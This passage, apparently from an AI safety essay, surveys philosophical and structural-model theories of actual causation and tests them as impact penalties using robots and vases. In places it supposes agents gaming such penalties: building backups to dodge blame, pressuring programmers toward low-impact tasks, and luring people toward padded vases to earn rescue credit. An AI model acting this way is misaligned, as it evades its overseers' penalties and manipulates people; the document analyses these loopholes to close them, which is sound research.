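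An agent might also build its own backup. This seems to add no impact to the first task, because the two agents together do only what one would have done. On the next task, each agent can treat its effects as ones that would have happened anyway, because the other agent would have caused them. A designer could make the agent count the backup's later consequences, but Arbital warns that an agent that minimizes its impact across tasks may have other bad incentives. For example, it might try to influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

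The but-for test would give the right answer in all the cases of preemption if the backup were absent, so a natural remedy is to ignore the backup somehow. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that philosophers have argued almost entirely about how to do this and hardly at all about why. For impact measures, the practical reason to ignore the backup is that any robot with a substitute could otherwise do damage without penalty.

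### Chains and copies of processes

Lewis first used chains of dependence in his 1973 theory, and they work well for early preemption. The first cart would not be halfway to the vase if the first robot had not set off. By the time the cart is there, the second robot has decided to stay at the door, so if the cart had vanished at that moment, the vase would have survived. Two steps of dependence therefore connect the first robot to the breakage.

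The second step relies on the rule that we keep the past as it was when we imagine a counterfactual. When we imagine the cart missing from the halfway point, we don't infer that the first robot must have stayed at the door and that the second would then have set off.

Late preemption is a counterexample to the theory. The second cart is still on its way when the first breaks the vase, so if the first cart were removed at any point before the collision, the second would break the vase instead. Trumping is also a counterexample, since the second robot's command would have tilted the shelf if the first robot's signal had disappeared on the way.

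Tracing causes through chains also gives some odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to walk on, so the boulder counts as a cause of the continued walk. Similarly, if a person sees the cart coming and lifts the vase out of its way, the cart's approach counts as a cause of the vase's survival. Lewis accepts such results. He thinks people resist them because they confuse what usually happens with what happened in this case, and he points out that historians routinely trace causes through chains. But an impact measure that gave credit for good effects in this way would reward a robot for driving at a vase if a person then moved the vase to safety.

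In 1986, Lewis added the idea of quasi-dependence to handle late preemption. In a run where the first cart moves exactly as it did but the second robot is absent, the breakage depends on the first cart. The process that leads from the cart to the breakage is the same in both runs, so if it is causal in one, it should be causal in the other.

If we only deleted each robot in turn and reran the simulation, we would blame both, because the second robot breaks the vase when the first is deleted. Under Lewis's version, the second robot is not to blame, because its actual process ended with a blow to an empty stand, whereas its process in the rerun ends with a broken vase.

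Quasi-dependence fails for trumping, which is why Lewis gave it up. The second robot's signal reaches the shelf just as it would if that robot were alone, so under quasi-dependence the second robot is also a cause. Someone who agrees with Hitchcock that trumping is not preemption could reply that this might be correct.

### When and how the vase broke

Another response to late preemption is that the second cart would have caused a different breakage, one that happened a second later and left the pieces elsewhere. If any change in time or manner makes a breakage a different event, then the actual breakage did depend on the first cart.

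Lewis thinks this is sometimes the right answer. Everyone dies eventually, but the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly still caused his death, because he would otherwise have died a different death. But if a vase had broken a second later than it did, we would ordinarily call it the same breakage. The strategy also produces far too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of death. Even the gravity of a distant planet slightly changes how the vase breaks. As with chaotic effects, every act then counts as a cause of almost everything that follows it.

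Williamson (2019), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, defends the strategy and finds Lewis's criticisms unpersuasive. Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, replies that spurious causes are a bigger problem for the strategy than for Lewis's original theory, and that the strategy still doesn't deal adequately with late preemption.

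L. A. Paul proposed a more moderate version in 1998. It allows that the same event could have happened later, but counts an action as a cause if, without it, the event would have happened later or not at all. Only the first cart hastened the breakage. An impact penalty applied at every step already works somewhat like this. If the first robot breaks the vase one step before the second would have, it is penalized for that one step. But the penalty would be tiny compared with the damage, and a robot could avoid it if its backup acted at exactly the same time.

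Lewis and Paul both think that delaying an event should count as causing it, just as hastening it does. Jonathan Bennett's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, shows a problem with this view. Rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. It seems right to say that the rain caused the delay, but wrong to say that it caused the fire. On the same view, if a robot got in the person's way for a minute and so delayed an accident by a minute, the robot would be a cause of the accident.

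Lewis's theory of 2000 generalizes these ideas. Lewis calls a version of an event that differs slightly in time or manner an "alteration", and leaves open whether it is still the same event. An event C influences an event E if there is a substantial range of alterations C₁, C₂, … of C, none too distant from what happened, and a range of alterations E₁, E₂, … of E, at least some of which differ, such that if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred, and likewise for each later pair. C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E.

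In late preemption, the vase would have broken differently if the first cart had been heavier, faster or a little further to the left, while the same changes to the second cart would have made almost no difference. The theory also handles trumping, because the shelf would have risen if the first robot had told it to, while a different command from the second robot would have had no effect.

Lewis still needs chains of influence, because a precise enough backup can remove all of a cause's direct influence on its effect. In his example, which comes from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and will take control if Jones is about to do anything other than what she wants. Jones does what she wants without her intervening. Any change in his initial brain state would have led to the same behaviour, yet that state caused what he did.

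Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, uses one example to argue that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Pam has a single button, and Bob has a huge switchboard. Pam presses her button and electrocutes Vic, while Bob only watches. Pam obviously caused the electrocution, even though how she presses the button makes no difference to what happens to Vic. Bob did nothing, but he has the greater influence by Lewis's measure, because small changes in his behaviour could have altered the shock in many ways.

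Trumping can reduce the first robot's influence to zero. Suppose that at midnight the shelf carries out the first command it received that day. The first robot, which can send only the command "tilt", sends it at noon, and the second robot sends the same command at 6 p.m. Without the first robot, the vase would have fallen at the same time and in the same way. Lewis's answer to trumping therefore works only if the robot whose command is carried out could have sent other commands.

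Lewis could reply that Bob's using the switchboard is too distant an alteration of his just watching. Schaffer calls this ad hoc, since applying the theory requires considering what would have happened if Pam had just watched instead of pressing her button. Noordhof (2001) finds important defects in Schaffer's argument, but develops one of the cases into a further challenge to the theory. He also suggests that the theory gets trumping wrong, although trumping was Lewis's motive for proposing it.

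The switchboard objection is the more serious one for an impact measure. A robot that could move the vase in many ways but leaves it alone has a lot of influence over it, so a measure based on influence would penalize the robot for what it could have done.

Schaffer concludes that Lewis's theories lack the idea of a physical process leading from cause to effect, which he calls "effluence". In his own view, an act can be a cause if a process that produces the effect depends on the act, even if the process didn't start with it. This doesn't require contact between cause and effect, so omissions can count as causes.

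### Sufficient sets

In law, Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, asked whether the action was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), rather than whether the outcome needed the action. Under the test as stated in *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001), an action is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without the action.

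This test handles symmetric overdetermination well. The first cart's collision, the fragility of the vase and the hardness of the floor are together enough to break the vase without the second cart, but the fragility and the hardness are not enough without a collision. The same reasoning applies to the second cart, so both collisions are causes. The test also works when no single action is enough. If five people each put a drop of poison in a cup and three drops are fatal, each drop is a necessary part of a fatal set of three.

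Late preemption is harder. Wright discusses a ship that can't reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the channel. A second bridge has collapsed further on. He says the second collapse is not a cause, because it could delay the ship only if the ship reached it. Fumerton and Kress disagree. They argue that the second bridge blocked the only route while the ship was still below it. Given the laws of nature, those facts guaranteed that the ship would not arrive, and the second collapse was a necessary part of them.

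In the vase room, the second cart was moving towards the vase, and nothing was going to stop it or move the vase out of its way. Those facts guaranteed that the vase would be broken a few seconds later, whatever the first cart did. The second robot is therefore a cause under the NESS test, although the second cart hit an empty stand. The second robot is also a cause under this test in the trumping case, because its command was sufficient as long as the first robot sent no conflicting command.

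Wright could require the set to be causally sufficient, and he told Fumerton and Kress that he meant this. The second cart's approach might guarantee a broken vase without being part of what caused it, just as a falling barometer can reliably signal a storm without causing it. Fumerton and Kress object that a definition of causation can't rely on an unexplained idea of causal sufficiency. A designer who has a causal model can accept this circularity, as with the earlier circular rules, but would still need a precise rule for finding the sufficient sets in the model.

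Chance causes a separate difficulty. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays. Planting it does not guarantee an explosion, so the person who planted it passes the but-for test but not the NESS test. Counting anyone who passes at least one of the tests as a cause doesn't solve the problem, because if a neighbour has planted a reliable bomb that would have exploded ten minutes later, the person who planted the first bomb passes neither.

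The table shows which robot counts as a cause under each test, if we ignore negligible influences and assume that the first robot could have sent the shelf other commands.

| Test | Early preemption | Late preemption | Trumping | Symmetric overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict | first | first | first | both, or only the pair |
| But-for test | neither | neither | neither | neither |
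| Chains of dependence | first | neither | neither | neither |
| Quasi-dependence | first | first | both | both |
| Finer events | first | first | neither | both |
| Influence | first | first | first | both |
| NESS, with laws of nature | both | both | both | both |
| NESS, with causal sufficiency | first | first | unclear | both |

Under the version of NESS that uses laws of nature, even the robot waiting at the door counts as a cause, because its readiness to act, together with the fact that the first cart would break the vase if it set off, guaranteed that the vase would break. Influence matches the usual verdict in every column, but only because the table leaves out Schaffer's variants.

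Some philosophers still defend the simple test. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) and a 2021 paper by Northcott both deny that preemption refutes it, and the 1999 paper argues that the search for a replacement was premature. Even if these papers are right about what "cause" means, a penalty that exempts both robots would still encourage them to break the vase.

### What the group did

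In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit keeps the but-for test but applies it to groups. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither shooter alone made a difference, but the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. Parfit concludes that they harmed the victim together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

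This directly answers the backup AGI problem. The baseline for the two robots in the hall becomes a run where neither acts and all ten vases survive, so the pair has an impact of ten.

However, idle members can always be added to a group. Suppose a third robot is charging in the next room. The vases would have survived if all three robots had acted differently, so the group of three passes the test too. Without some restriction, any bystander could be blamed for a harm by being added to the group that caused it. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes the third robot, because the first two could have saved the vases without it. If the second robot breaks a vase alone, the smallest group contains only that robot, so the first is not to blame.

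With this restriction, one robot's action no longer excuses the other's. Suppose every member of the smallest group receives the full penalty of 3. Whichever route the second robot takes, the first gets 7 for the straight line and 9 for the detour, so the detour is now better.

There can be more than one smallest group. In the case of the five drops of poison, at least three people would have had to hold back to save the victim. Any three of the five form a smallest group, so there are ten such groups, and each person belongs to six. A designer could penalize everyone who belongs to at least one, but would still have to decide whether to give each of them the full penalty or only a share.

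The group test also doesn't distinguish a preempting cause from its backup. In all four vase cases, the smallest group contains both robots. Parfit accepts a similar result when a victim drinks a fatal poison but someone else kills him before it takes effect. In his view, the poisoner and the killer harmed the victim together. For training robots, this mistake is tolerable in late preemption, since the second robot was also driving at the vase and should learn not to. It is harder to defend in early preemption, where the second robot never left the door. A designer may want to change that robot's dangerous instructions, but an owner who asks which robot broke the vase would get the wrong answer.

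## Structural definitions of an actual cause

In 2001 Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of an actual cause that uses a structural causal model to remove the backup in cases of preemption. When we imagine the run without the first robot's action, we also hold some other variables at chosen values so that the second robot can't take over. These variables and their values are called a contingency. Halpern and Pearl revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The three versions differ mainly in which contingencies they allow.

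*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the latest and simplest definition, in which a contingency may hold variables only at their actual values.

### The three conditions

Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be an outcome such as "V = 1". Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if:

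1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and φ, so both the cause and the outcome occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ. In words, the outcome disappears when we change X and hold W as it was.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Without this rule, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping a cigarette and sneezing.

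If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every individual action that passes that test is a cause under the definition, and other actions may be too. When a cause consists of several variables, Halpern calls each variable "part of a cause".

### One cart a second ahead of the other

In late preemption, both robots take the straight line and the first cart arrives a second early. Let R1 and R2 be 1 if the first and second robots take the straight line, and let H1 and H2 be 1 if their carts hit the vase. The equations are

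H1 = R1, H2 = R2 · (1 − H1), V = max(H1, H2).

The second equation means that the second cart hits the vase only if the first has not already knocked it away. In the actual context, R1 = R2 = 1, so H1 = 1, H2 = 0 and V = 1.

| Intervention | H1 | H2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R1 ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 ← 0, with H2 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R2 ← 0, with any of R1, H1 and H2 held | 1 | 0 | 1 |

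The second row is the but-for test, which the first robot fails. In the third row we hold fixed that the second cart did not hit the vase (H2 = 0). The vase then survives without the first robot, so R1 = 1 is a cause. Holding variables fixed does not make the second robot's action a cause, because H1 is 1 whatever we hold, and the vase still breaks. Changing both actions would also save the vase, but changing R1 with H2 held is already enough, so the third condition excludes the pair, and the second robot's action is not part of any cause.

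The third row describes a strange run in which the second cart drives at an intact vase but doesn't hit it. Halpern defends such contingencies by pointing to how people argue about these cases. To show that the first robot broke the vase, we would say that its cart hit the vase and the second cart didn't, and the definition holds that second fact fixed.

Early preemption, where the second robot sets off only if the first does not (R2 = 1 − R1), is easier to handle. Holding R2 at its actual value of 0 keeps the second robot at the door, so the vase survives if the first robot does not set off.

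### Both carts at once

In symmetric overdetermination, neither cart gets in the other's way, so H1 = R1, H2 = R2 and V = max(H1, H2). If we take away the first robot's action, the second cart still breaks the vase, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this because H2 is actually 1. The same is true of the second robot's action. If we take away both actions, the vase survives, so the two actions together are a cause and each is only part of it.

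Under the original 2001 definition, each action is a cause by itself. This definition allows contingencies that never occurred, so we can set R2 to 0, and then the vase breaks if and only if the first robot drives into it.

Such freedom would also make the second robot a cause in late preemption, since the breakage depends on R2 once we set R1 to 0. The original definition prevents this by also requiring that, with the suspected cause and the contingency in place, the outcome still occurs when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The second robot fails this condition because the vase survives if R1 = 0, R2 = 1 and we return H2 to 0.

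The extra condition was too weak. Suppose one robot releases the brake on a trolley, nobody pushes the trolley, and another robot drives a cart into the vase. The vase breaks if someone both releases and pushes the trolley, or if the cart hits it. Under the original definition, releasing the brake is a cause, because it would have mattered if someone had pushed the trolley and the cart had stayed away. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case of this form, about a loaded gun that nobody fired, and it led to the 2005 revision. The revision also requires that the outcome still occur when we impose only part of the contingency. If the cart stays away and nobody pushes the trolley, the vase doesn't break, so releasing the brake is no longer a cause. The modified definition doesn't need this requirement, because under it we can't imagine a push that didn't happen.

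A pollution example in Halpern's paper shows another advantage of keeping to actual values. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the older versions, whether B is also a cause depends on options that A never used. B is a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing.

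A designer who adopts the modified definition has to penalize actions that are parts of causes as well as actions that are causes by themselves. Otherwise, two robots that hit the vase together would both escape the penalty, as they do under the but-for test.

### Verdicts that change with the variables

If the model of late preemption had no variables for which cart hit the vase, its only equation would be V = max(R1, R2), the same as for a simultaneous collision. Each robot would then be part of the cause. This seems acceptable, since the model would lack the information that distinguishes the robots, though a camera could supply it.

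Adding variables can also change the verdict even when the model seems complete. Suppose the carts hit the vase together, and an engineer adds a variable Q for "only the second cart hit", with Q = R2 · (1 − R1) and V = max(R1, Q). The new model predicts the same breakages as the old one. Q is actually 0, and if we hold Q at 0 and remove the first robot's action, the vase survives. The first robot is now a cause by itself, and the second is not part of any cause. If the engineer instead adds three variables, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", each robot becomes a cause by itself.

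Halpern, who gives this example with lightning and a dropped match, regards it as a feature of the definition. In his view, a modeller who includes a variable for a mechanism is interested in whether that mechanism operated. This is a fair reply if the aim is to answer someone's question about a fire, but much less so if the aim is to set a penalty, because the second robot's manufacturer could clear the robot by choosing which mechanisms to include in the model.

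The choice of variables can also determine whether a harmless action counts as a cause. In Halpern's example, an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track, but both tracks lead to the same station. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. If "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, flipping the switch is a cause, because we can hold fixed that the train did not go left and then undo the switch, so that the train takes neither track and does not arrive.

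*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an infinite sequence of models, each with one more variable than the last, in which the same event is alternately a cause and not a cause. That result predates the modified definition, but the example of the two carts shows that the modified definition isn't stable either. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective for this reason, even if the equations describe objective features of the world. A designer could at least fix the list of variables before the first run, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to suit a verdict.

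### Bogus prevention and the limits of equations

An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts an antidote in it, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Philosophers call this bogus prevention. An example in the vase room would be a robot that puts padding around the vase on a day when the person never comes near it.

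Under the original and 2005 definitions, the padding causes the vase to survive, because it would have made the difference if the person had stumbled. Under the modified definition, the padding is not a cause by itself, since the person did stay away, but it is part of a cause that also includes the person's absence. This is awkward for a designer who counts parts of causes in order to include the two carts, because the padding is then counted too.

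The padded vase and the simultaneous collision go together because their models differ only in the names of the variables. For the vase, let G = 1 if the robot pads it, N = 1 if nobody stumbles into it, and S = 1 if it survives. Then S = max(G, N), and both G and N are 1. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the padding exactly as it treats a cart. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) calls this the problem of isomorphism.

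We could try to separate the cases by adding another variable, for "the padding stopped someone". That variable is 0, and by the same calculation as for Q, the padding is then not even part of a cause. But we cleared the second robot the same way. If we add variables for all three possibilities, as a neutral modeller might, the padding becomes a full cause. The modeller can get the intuitive answer in both cases only if they already know it when choosing the variables.

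Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation must involve more than the equations, and added information about what is normal. I think the isomorphism argument shows that no purely structural definition can match ordinary judgement without some addition of this kind.

In a variant that is more worrying for training, the person walks close to the vase only because they can see that it is padded. If we hold their path fixed and remove the padding, the vase breaks, so all three versions count the padding as a cause of the vase's survival, even though the vase would never have been in danger without it. A robot given credit for every rescue it caused could earn more by luring people towards padded vases. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic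 (2022) trace such errors to how these definitions treat agents that respond to one another.

### How hard it is to check

Even when everyone agrees on the model, finding the causes can take too long. Each variable outside the suspected cause may be held fixed or left free, so 30 such variables give more than a billion contingencies to check.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed contingency, but finding one that works may be hard. The proof builds a model in which each choice of the model's variables to hold fixed corresponds to an assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula. A fast test for causes would therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can be true, which is the standard hard problem in NP.

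When a cause may contain several variables, the problem is complete for the class Dᴾ, whose problems combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the NP question is whether a suitable contingency exists, and the coNP question is whether no smaller part of the cause is itself a cause.

Deciding whether something is a cause is harder under the older definitions, because one must find a contingency and then check every way of returning variables to their actual values. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz showed in 2002 that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, under the original definition. Gadi Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed in 2014 that it is complete for D₂ᴾ, the corresponding class for causes with several variables, under the 2005 definition.

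These are worst cases, and finding causes is easy in a vase room with five variables. It would be harder for an impact penalty that had to find them at every step of training in a model with hundreds of variables.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) avoids an exact search by using random draws to estimate a weighted average over contingencies, rather than determining whether any suitable contingency exists. Its scores agreed with the results of actual causality in all ten checks, which included preemption and overdetermination. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. However, the sample may miss a rare contingency, and in the worst case finding it takes as long as the exact search.

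### A definition from sufficient sets

The NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, had no precise account of causal sufficiency. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, uses structural models to supply one. A setting of some variables is "directly sufficient" for an outcome if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. It is "strongly sufficient" if a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from it to the outcome. On the definition that Beckers prefers, X = x is a cause if:

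- together with some other actual facts W = w, it is strongly sufficient for the outcome along some network N of variables, and
- for some alternative x′, the setting X = x′ with the same facts is not strongly sufficient along N or any part of N.

A minimality condition applies as before.

Beckers proves that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition follows from the same recipe with a weaker notion of sufficiency, which requires only that the outcome follow in the actual context when everything else runs as usual. The two older versions of the definition do not fit the recipe.

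In late preemption, R1 = 1 guarantees that the first cart hits the vase, and this hit guarantees a breakage, while R1 = 0 guarantees neither. The first robot is therefore a cause. The second robot is not, because its action guarantees a breakage only in combination with facts about the first robot that are sufficient without it. If both carts hit together, each hit is sufficient by itself, so each robot is a cause and there is no need to decide whether parts of a joint cause count as causes.

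The difference matters when one robot copies another. Suppose the second robot drives at the vase whenever the first does, and both hit it at once, so R2 = R1 and V = max(R1, R2). Neither robot would have moved without the first robot's action, so the first robot passes the but-for test. Under the modified definition it is the only cause, and the third condition excludes the second robot even as part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour raised this objection in 2018 with the example of a gang that obeys its leader's order to join in a murder, and called the result morally intolerable. They say Halpern accepts it. An impact measure based on this definition would let a robot break vases without penalty as long as it only followed another robot's lead. Under Beckers's definition, both robots are causes.

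Beckers also finds the modified definition inconsistent, because small changes to an example change what qualifies as a cause. In a variant of the trolley example, one robot releases the trolley's brake, a second pushes the trolley into the vase, and a third hits the vase with a cart at the same moment. Under the modified definition, releasing the brake is part of a cause if the second and third robots act independently, or if the third drives the cart only because the second pushes the trolley. It is not part of a cause if the second pushes only because the third drives. Under Beckers's definition, releasing the brake is a cause in all three cases, and it stops being one only if nobody pushes the trolley.

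However, this definition does not solve bogus prevention. The padding is directly sufficient for the vase to survive, and its absence is not, so needless padding counts as a full cause. The definition is also sensitive to added variables, as Beckers later pointed out. Suppose the first robot stays at home and the second breaks the vase. If the model includes a variable for whether the first robot steers accurately, staying at home becomes a cause of the breakage, and a penalty based on this definition would punish the robot for not moving. This happens because staying at home guarantees a breakage by leaving the second robot free to break the vase, whereas setting out with unknown steering no longer guarantees one.

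Beckers's 2025 definition avoids that result. It lets us delete certain causal links from the model, and counts an action as a cause if the outcome might then have been different without the action. In late preemption, deleting the link from the second cart's hit to the breakage is enough to make the first robot a cause. The definition's verdicts otherwise almost always match those of the 2021 version, so it does not help with the padding either.

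### Removing the preempted actions

A structural model with a few variables poorly suits effects that build up over time, such as a slow leak that ruins a floor. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) instead uses a timed list of actions, some of which start or stop continuous changes.

Khan and colleagues illustrate the method with a nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures at second 5, and the temperature then rises by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails at second 15, which increases the rate to 100 degrees a second. Someone measures the radiation at second 20, the core passes the limit of 1,000 degrees at second 22, and someone repairs the pipe at second 26. To find what they call the primary cause, Khan and colleagues identify the condition that was driving the temperature when it passed the limit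 for good, and then the action that brought this condition about. The condition was a ruptured pipe with no cooling, and it began when the cooling system failed, so that failure is the primary cause. The rupture contributed but is not the primary cause, and the measurement had no effect on the temperature.

They check such verdicts with a modified but-for test. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If the effect still occurs and another action is now its primary cause, they replace that action too, and so on until no primary cause remains. They prove that if none of the driving conditions held at the start, the effect is then absent or the remaining sequence of actions is impossible. In the reactor, one replacement is enough, because without the cooling failure the core reaches only 685 degrees by the time of the repair.

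The same procedure handles late preemption. The first cart's hit is the primary cause because it changed the vase from whole to broken. If we remove that hit, the second cart's hit becomes the primary cause, and if we remove both hits, the vase survives.

But the test gives little evidence that the first robot is the right one to blame, since by the end both hits are gone. Khan and colleagues admit this, noting that their theorem would still hold if the cause were defined as the last action in the sequence that does anything, which would often be wrong. Whether the right robot is blamed therefore depends on how they identify the primary cause. Their account also covers only actions that happen one after another, with at most one primary cause, so it can't represent two carts that hit the vase at the same time. A modeller would have to put one of them first, and that one would take all the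 blame.

| Case | Original definition | Modified definition | Strong sufficiency | Removing preempted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cart a second ahead | first robot | first robot | first robot | first robot |
| Both carts at once | each robot | the pair; each is a part | each robot | not covered |
| Second robot copies the first, both hit at once | each robot | first robot only | each robot | not covered |
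| Needless padding | a cause of survival | part of a cause | a cause of survival | not covered |

The last account does not cover the padding because it applies only to effects that were absent at the start, and the vase was whole all along.

### An application to car crashes

Engineers have begun to use these ideas on failures of physical systems. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They collected 32 crashes, eight each on tracks with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with the others removed.

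They had to decide which obstacles could have contributed to a crash and when two crashes are the same. Both questions also arise for side effects. They considered only obstacles that the car's sensors had picked up, because an obstacle further down the track than the crash can't have contributed. In one run, they removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but in a different place. They therefore suggest grouping crashes by the obstacle the car hit, which is a practical answer to the old question of when a slightly different breakage is still the same event.

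An exhaustive search simulates the run with every subset of the observed obstacles. The faster method first simulates 200 random removals to rank the obstacles by how close each came to being decisive. It then adds obstacles in that order until the crash recurs, and looks for a smaller set among those added. The table gives medians.

| Obstacles on the track | Size of explanation | Simulations, exhaustive | Simulations, ranked |
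|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The explanations were short, and those from the ranked search matched those from the exhaustive search in size. The ranked search needed fewer simulations only on the two more crowded tracks, because on the others its 200 preliminary simulations outnumbered the ones it avoided. When Elimelech and colleagues skipped the final search for a smaller set, the number of simulations stayed close to 200, but the explanations grew to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles.

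These explanations are sets of obstacles sufficient for a crash, not causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense. Elimelech and colleagues leave the complementary search, for the smallest set whose removal would prevent the crash, to later work. The car's controller is the same in every simulation, so it cannot appear in an explanation. This suits an engineer who wants to know which layouts make the car crash, but an owner who wants to know whether the robot broke a vase would need a model whose variables include the robot's actions.

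## Actual causes when the laws leave room for chance

The definitions of an actual cause described so far start from a context, or a recorded list of actions, that fixes everything that happens. They don't directly apply to a bump that topples the vase on one run but not on the next. A modeller can add the missing details to the context, such as how the vase was balanced, so that the equations stay deterministic and only the context is uncertain. Or the modeller can accept equations that allow several outcomes from the same causes.

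### The probability of having been a cause

If all the chance is in the context, a deterministic definition gives a verdict for each context, and the only open question is which context was the actual one. Judea Pearl therefore defined a probability of actual causation. Given evidence e, it is

P(caused | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · A(u),

where A(u) is 1 if the action was an actual cause in context u and 0 if it was not.

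Urbaniak and colleagues work through Pearl's example of a desert traveller with two enemies. One puts cyanide in the traveller's water, and the other shoots the canteen, so the water drains out. Whether the traveller drinks before the water is gone is random. The traveller dies either way, of poison or of thirst. If both outcomes are equally likely and nobody examines the body, each enemy was the cause with probability 1/2. If a pathologist finds cyanide, the probability becomes 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the shooter. If the pathologist finds no cyanide, these probabilities are reversed.

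This works well when a hidden fact exists and evidence can reveal it. But a computer has to repeat the hard search for a suitable contingency in every context consistent with the evidence. The modeller also has to choose the hidden facts, because the breakage rates alone don't determine them.

### Equations with several possible outcomes

Suppose a treatment works only sometimes, and an untreated patient does not recover. A deterministic model must include a fact about whether this patient would have recovered with treatment. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to assuming such facts and would rather say that the patient might have recovered and might not have. This view can hold even if physics settles every outcome, because the details that settle it may not sort neatly into variables with stable effects.

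In a nondeterministic model, an equation gives a set of one or more possible values instead of a single value. Let C = 1 if the cart runs into the vase's stand and V = 1 if the vase breaks, and leave the person out of the model. Since the vase breaks in 10% of runs without the cart, the equation is

V = 1 if C = 1, and V ∈ {0, 1} if C = 0.

Counterfactuals follow Beckers's rule for keeping the actual results of chance. A variable keeps its actual value if none of its direct causes change, and otherwise it may take any value that its equation allows. An outcome "might" have occurred if this rule allows it. The formula ⟨X ← x′⟩ Y ≠ y means that Y might have differed from y if X had been x′. The outcome Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x if both occurred and ⟨X ← x′⟩ Y ≠ y holds for some alternative x′.

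Suppose the cart hits the stand (C = 1) and the vase breaks (V = 1). If we set C to 0, V can be either 0 or 1. The vase might have survived, so the breakage depends on the collision. Now suppose the robot stays away (C = 0) and the vase breaks anyway. Setting C to 1 also gives V = 1, so the robot's absence made no difference.

However, "might" is a weak condition, and it gives a strange result when the outcome is uncertain under both options. For example, the short cut, which shakes the floor, has a 30% risk of breaking the vase, and the detour has a 10% risk. The equation is V ∈ {0, 1} on both paths. If the vase breaks while the robot is on the detour, it might have survived had the robot taken the short cut, so the breakage depends on the robot's choice of the safer path.

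The sets can't express that one path is three times as dangerous as the other. Models with probabilities can, but Beckers leaves a probabilistic definition of actual causation to future work.

Using separate variables for the person's accident and the fall from shaking removes the strange result, as it did for fresh draws. If the agent took the detour, only the person can have broken the vase, and we hold that accident fixed when we imagine the agent taking the short cut.

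### Dependence in a simplified model

"Might" dependence does not solve preemption by itself. In the standard example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. The equations have the same form as those for two carts arriving a second apart, with ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, and BS for the shattering:

SH = ST, BH = BT · (1 − SH), BS = max(SH, BH).

Billy's rock is a backup, so Beckers also looks for dependence in simplified models, which leave out some of the causal links. A modeller may remove a link between two variables only if

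- no indirect route between them remains, and
- the variable's remaining direct causes, at their actual values, were enough by themselves for the value it took.

The equation then allows every value that the missing cause could have produced. An action is an actual cause if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in the original model or in a permitted simplification.

The link from Billy's hit to the shattering qualifies, because Suzy's hit was enough to shatter the bottle. Without that link, the equation becomes BS = 1 if SH = 1, and BS ∈ {0, 1} if SH = 0. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have stayed whole, so her throw is an actual cause.

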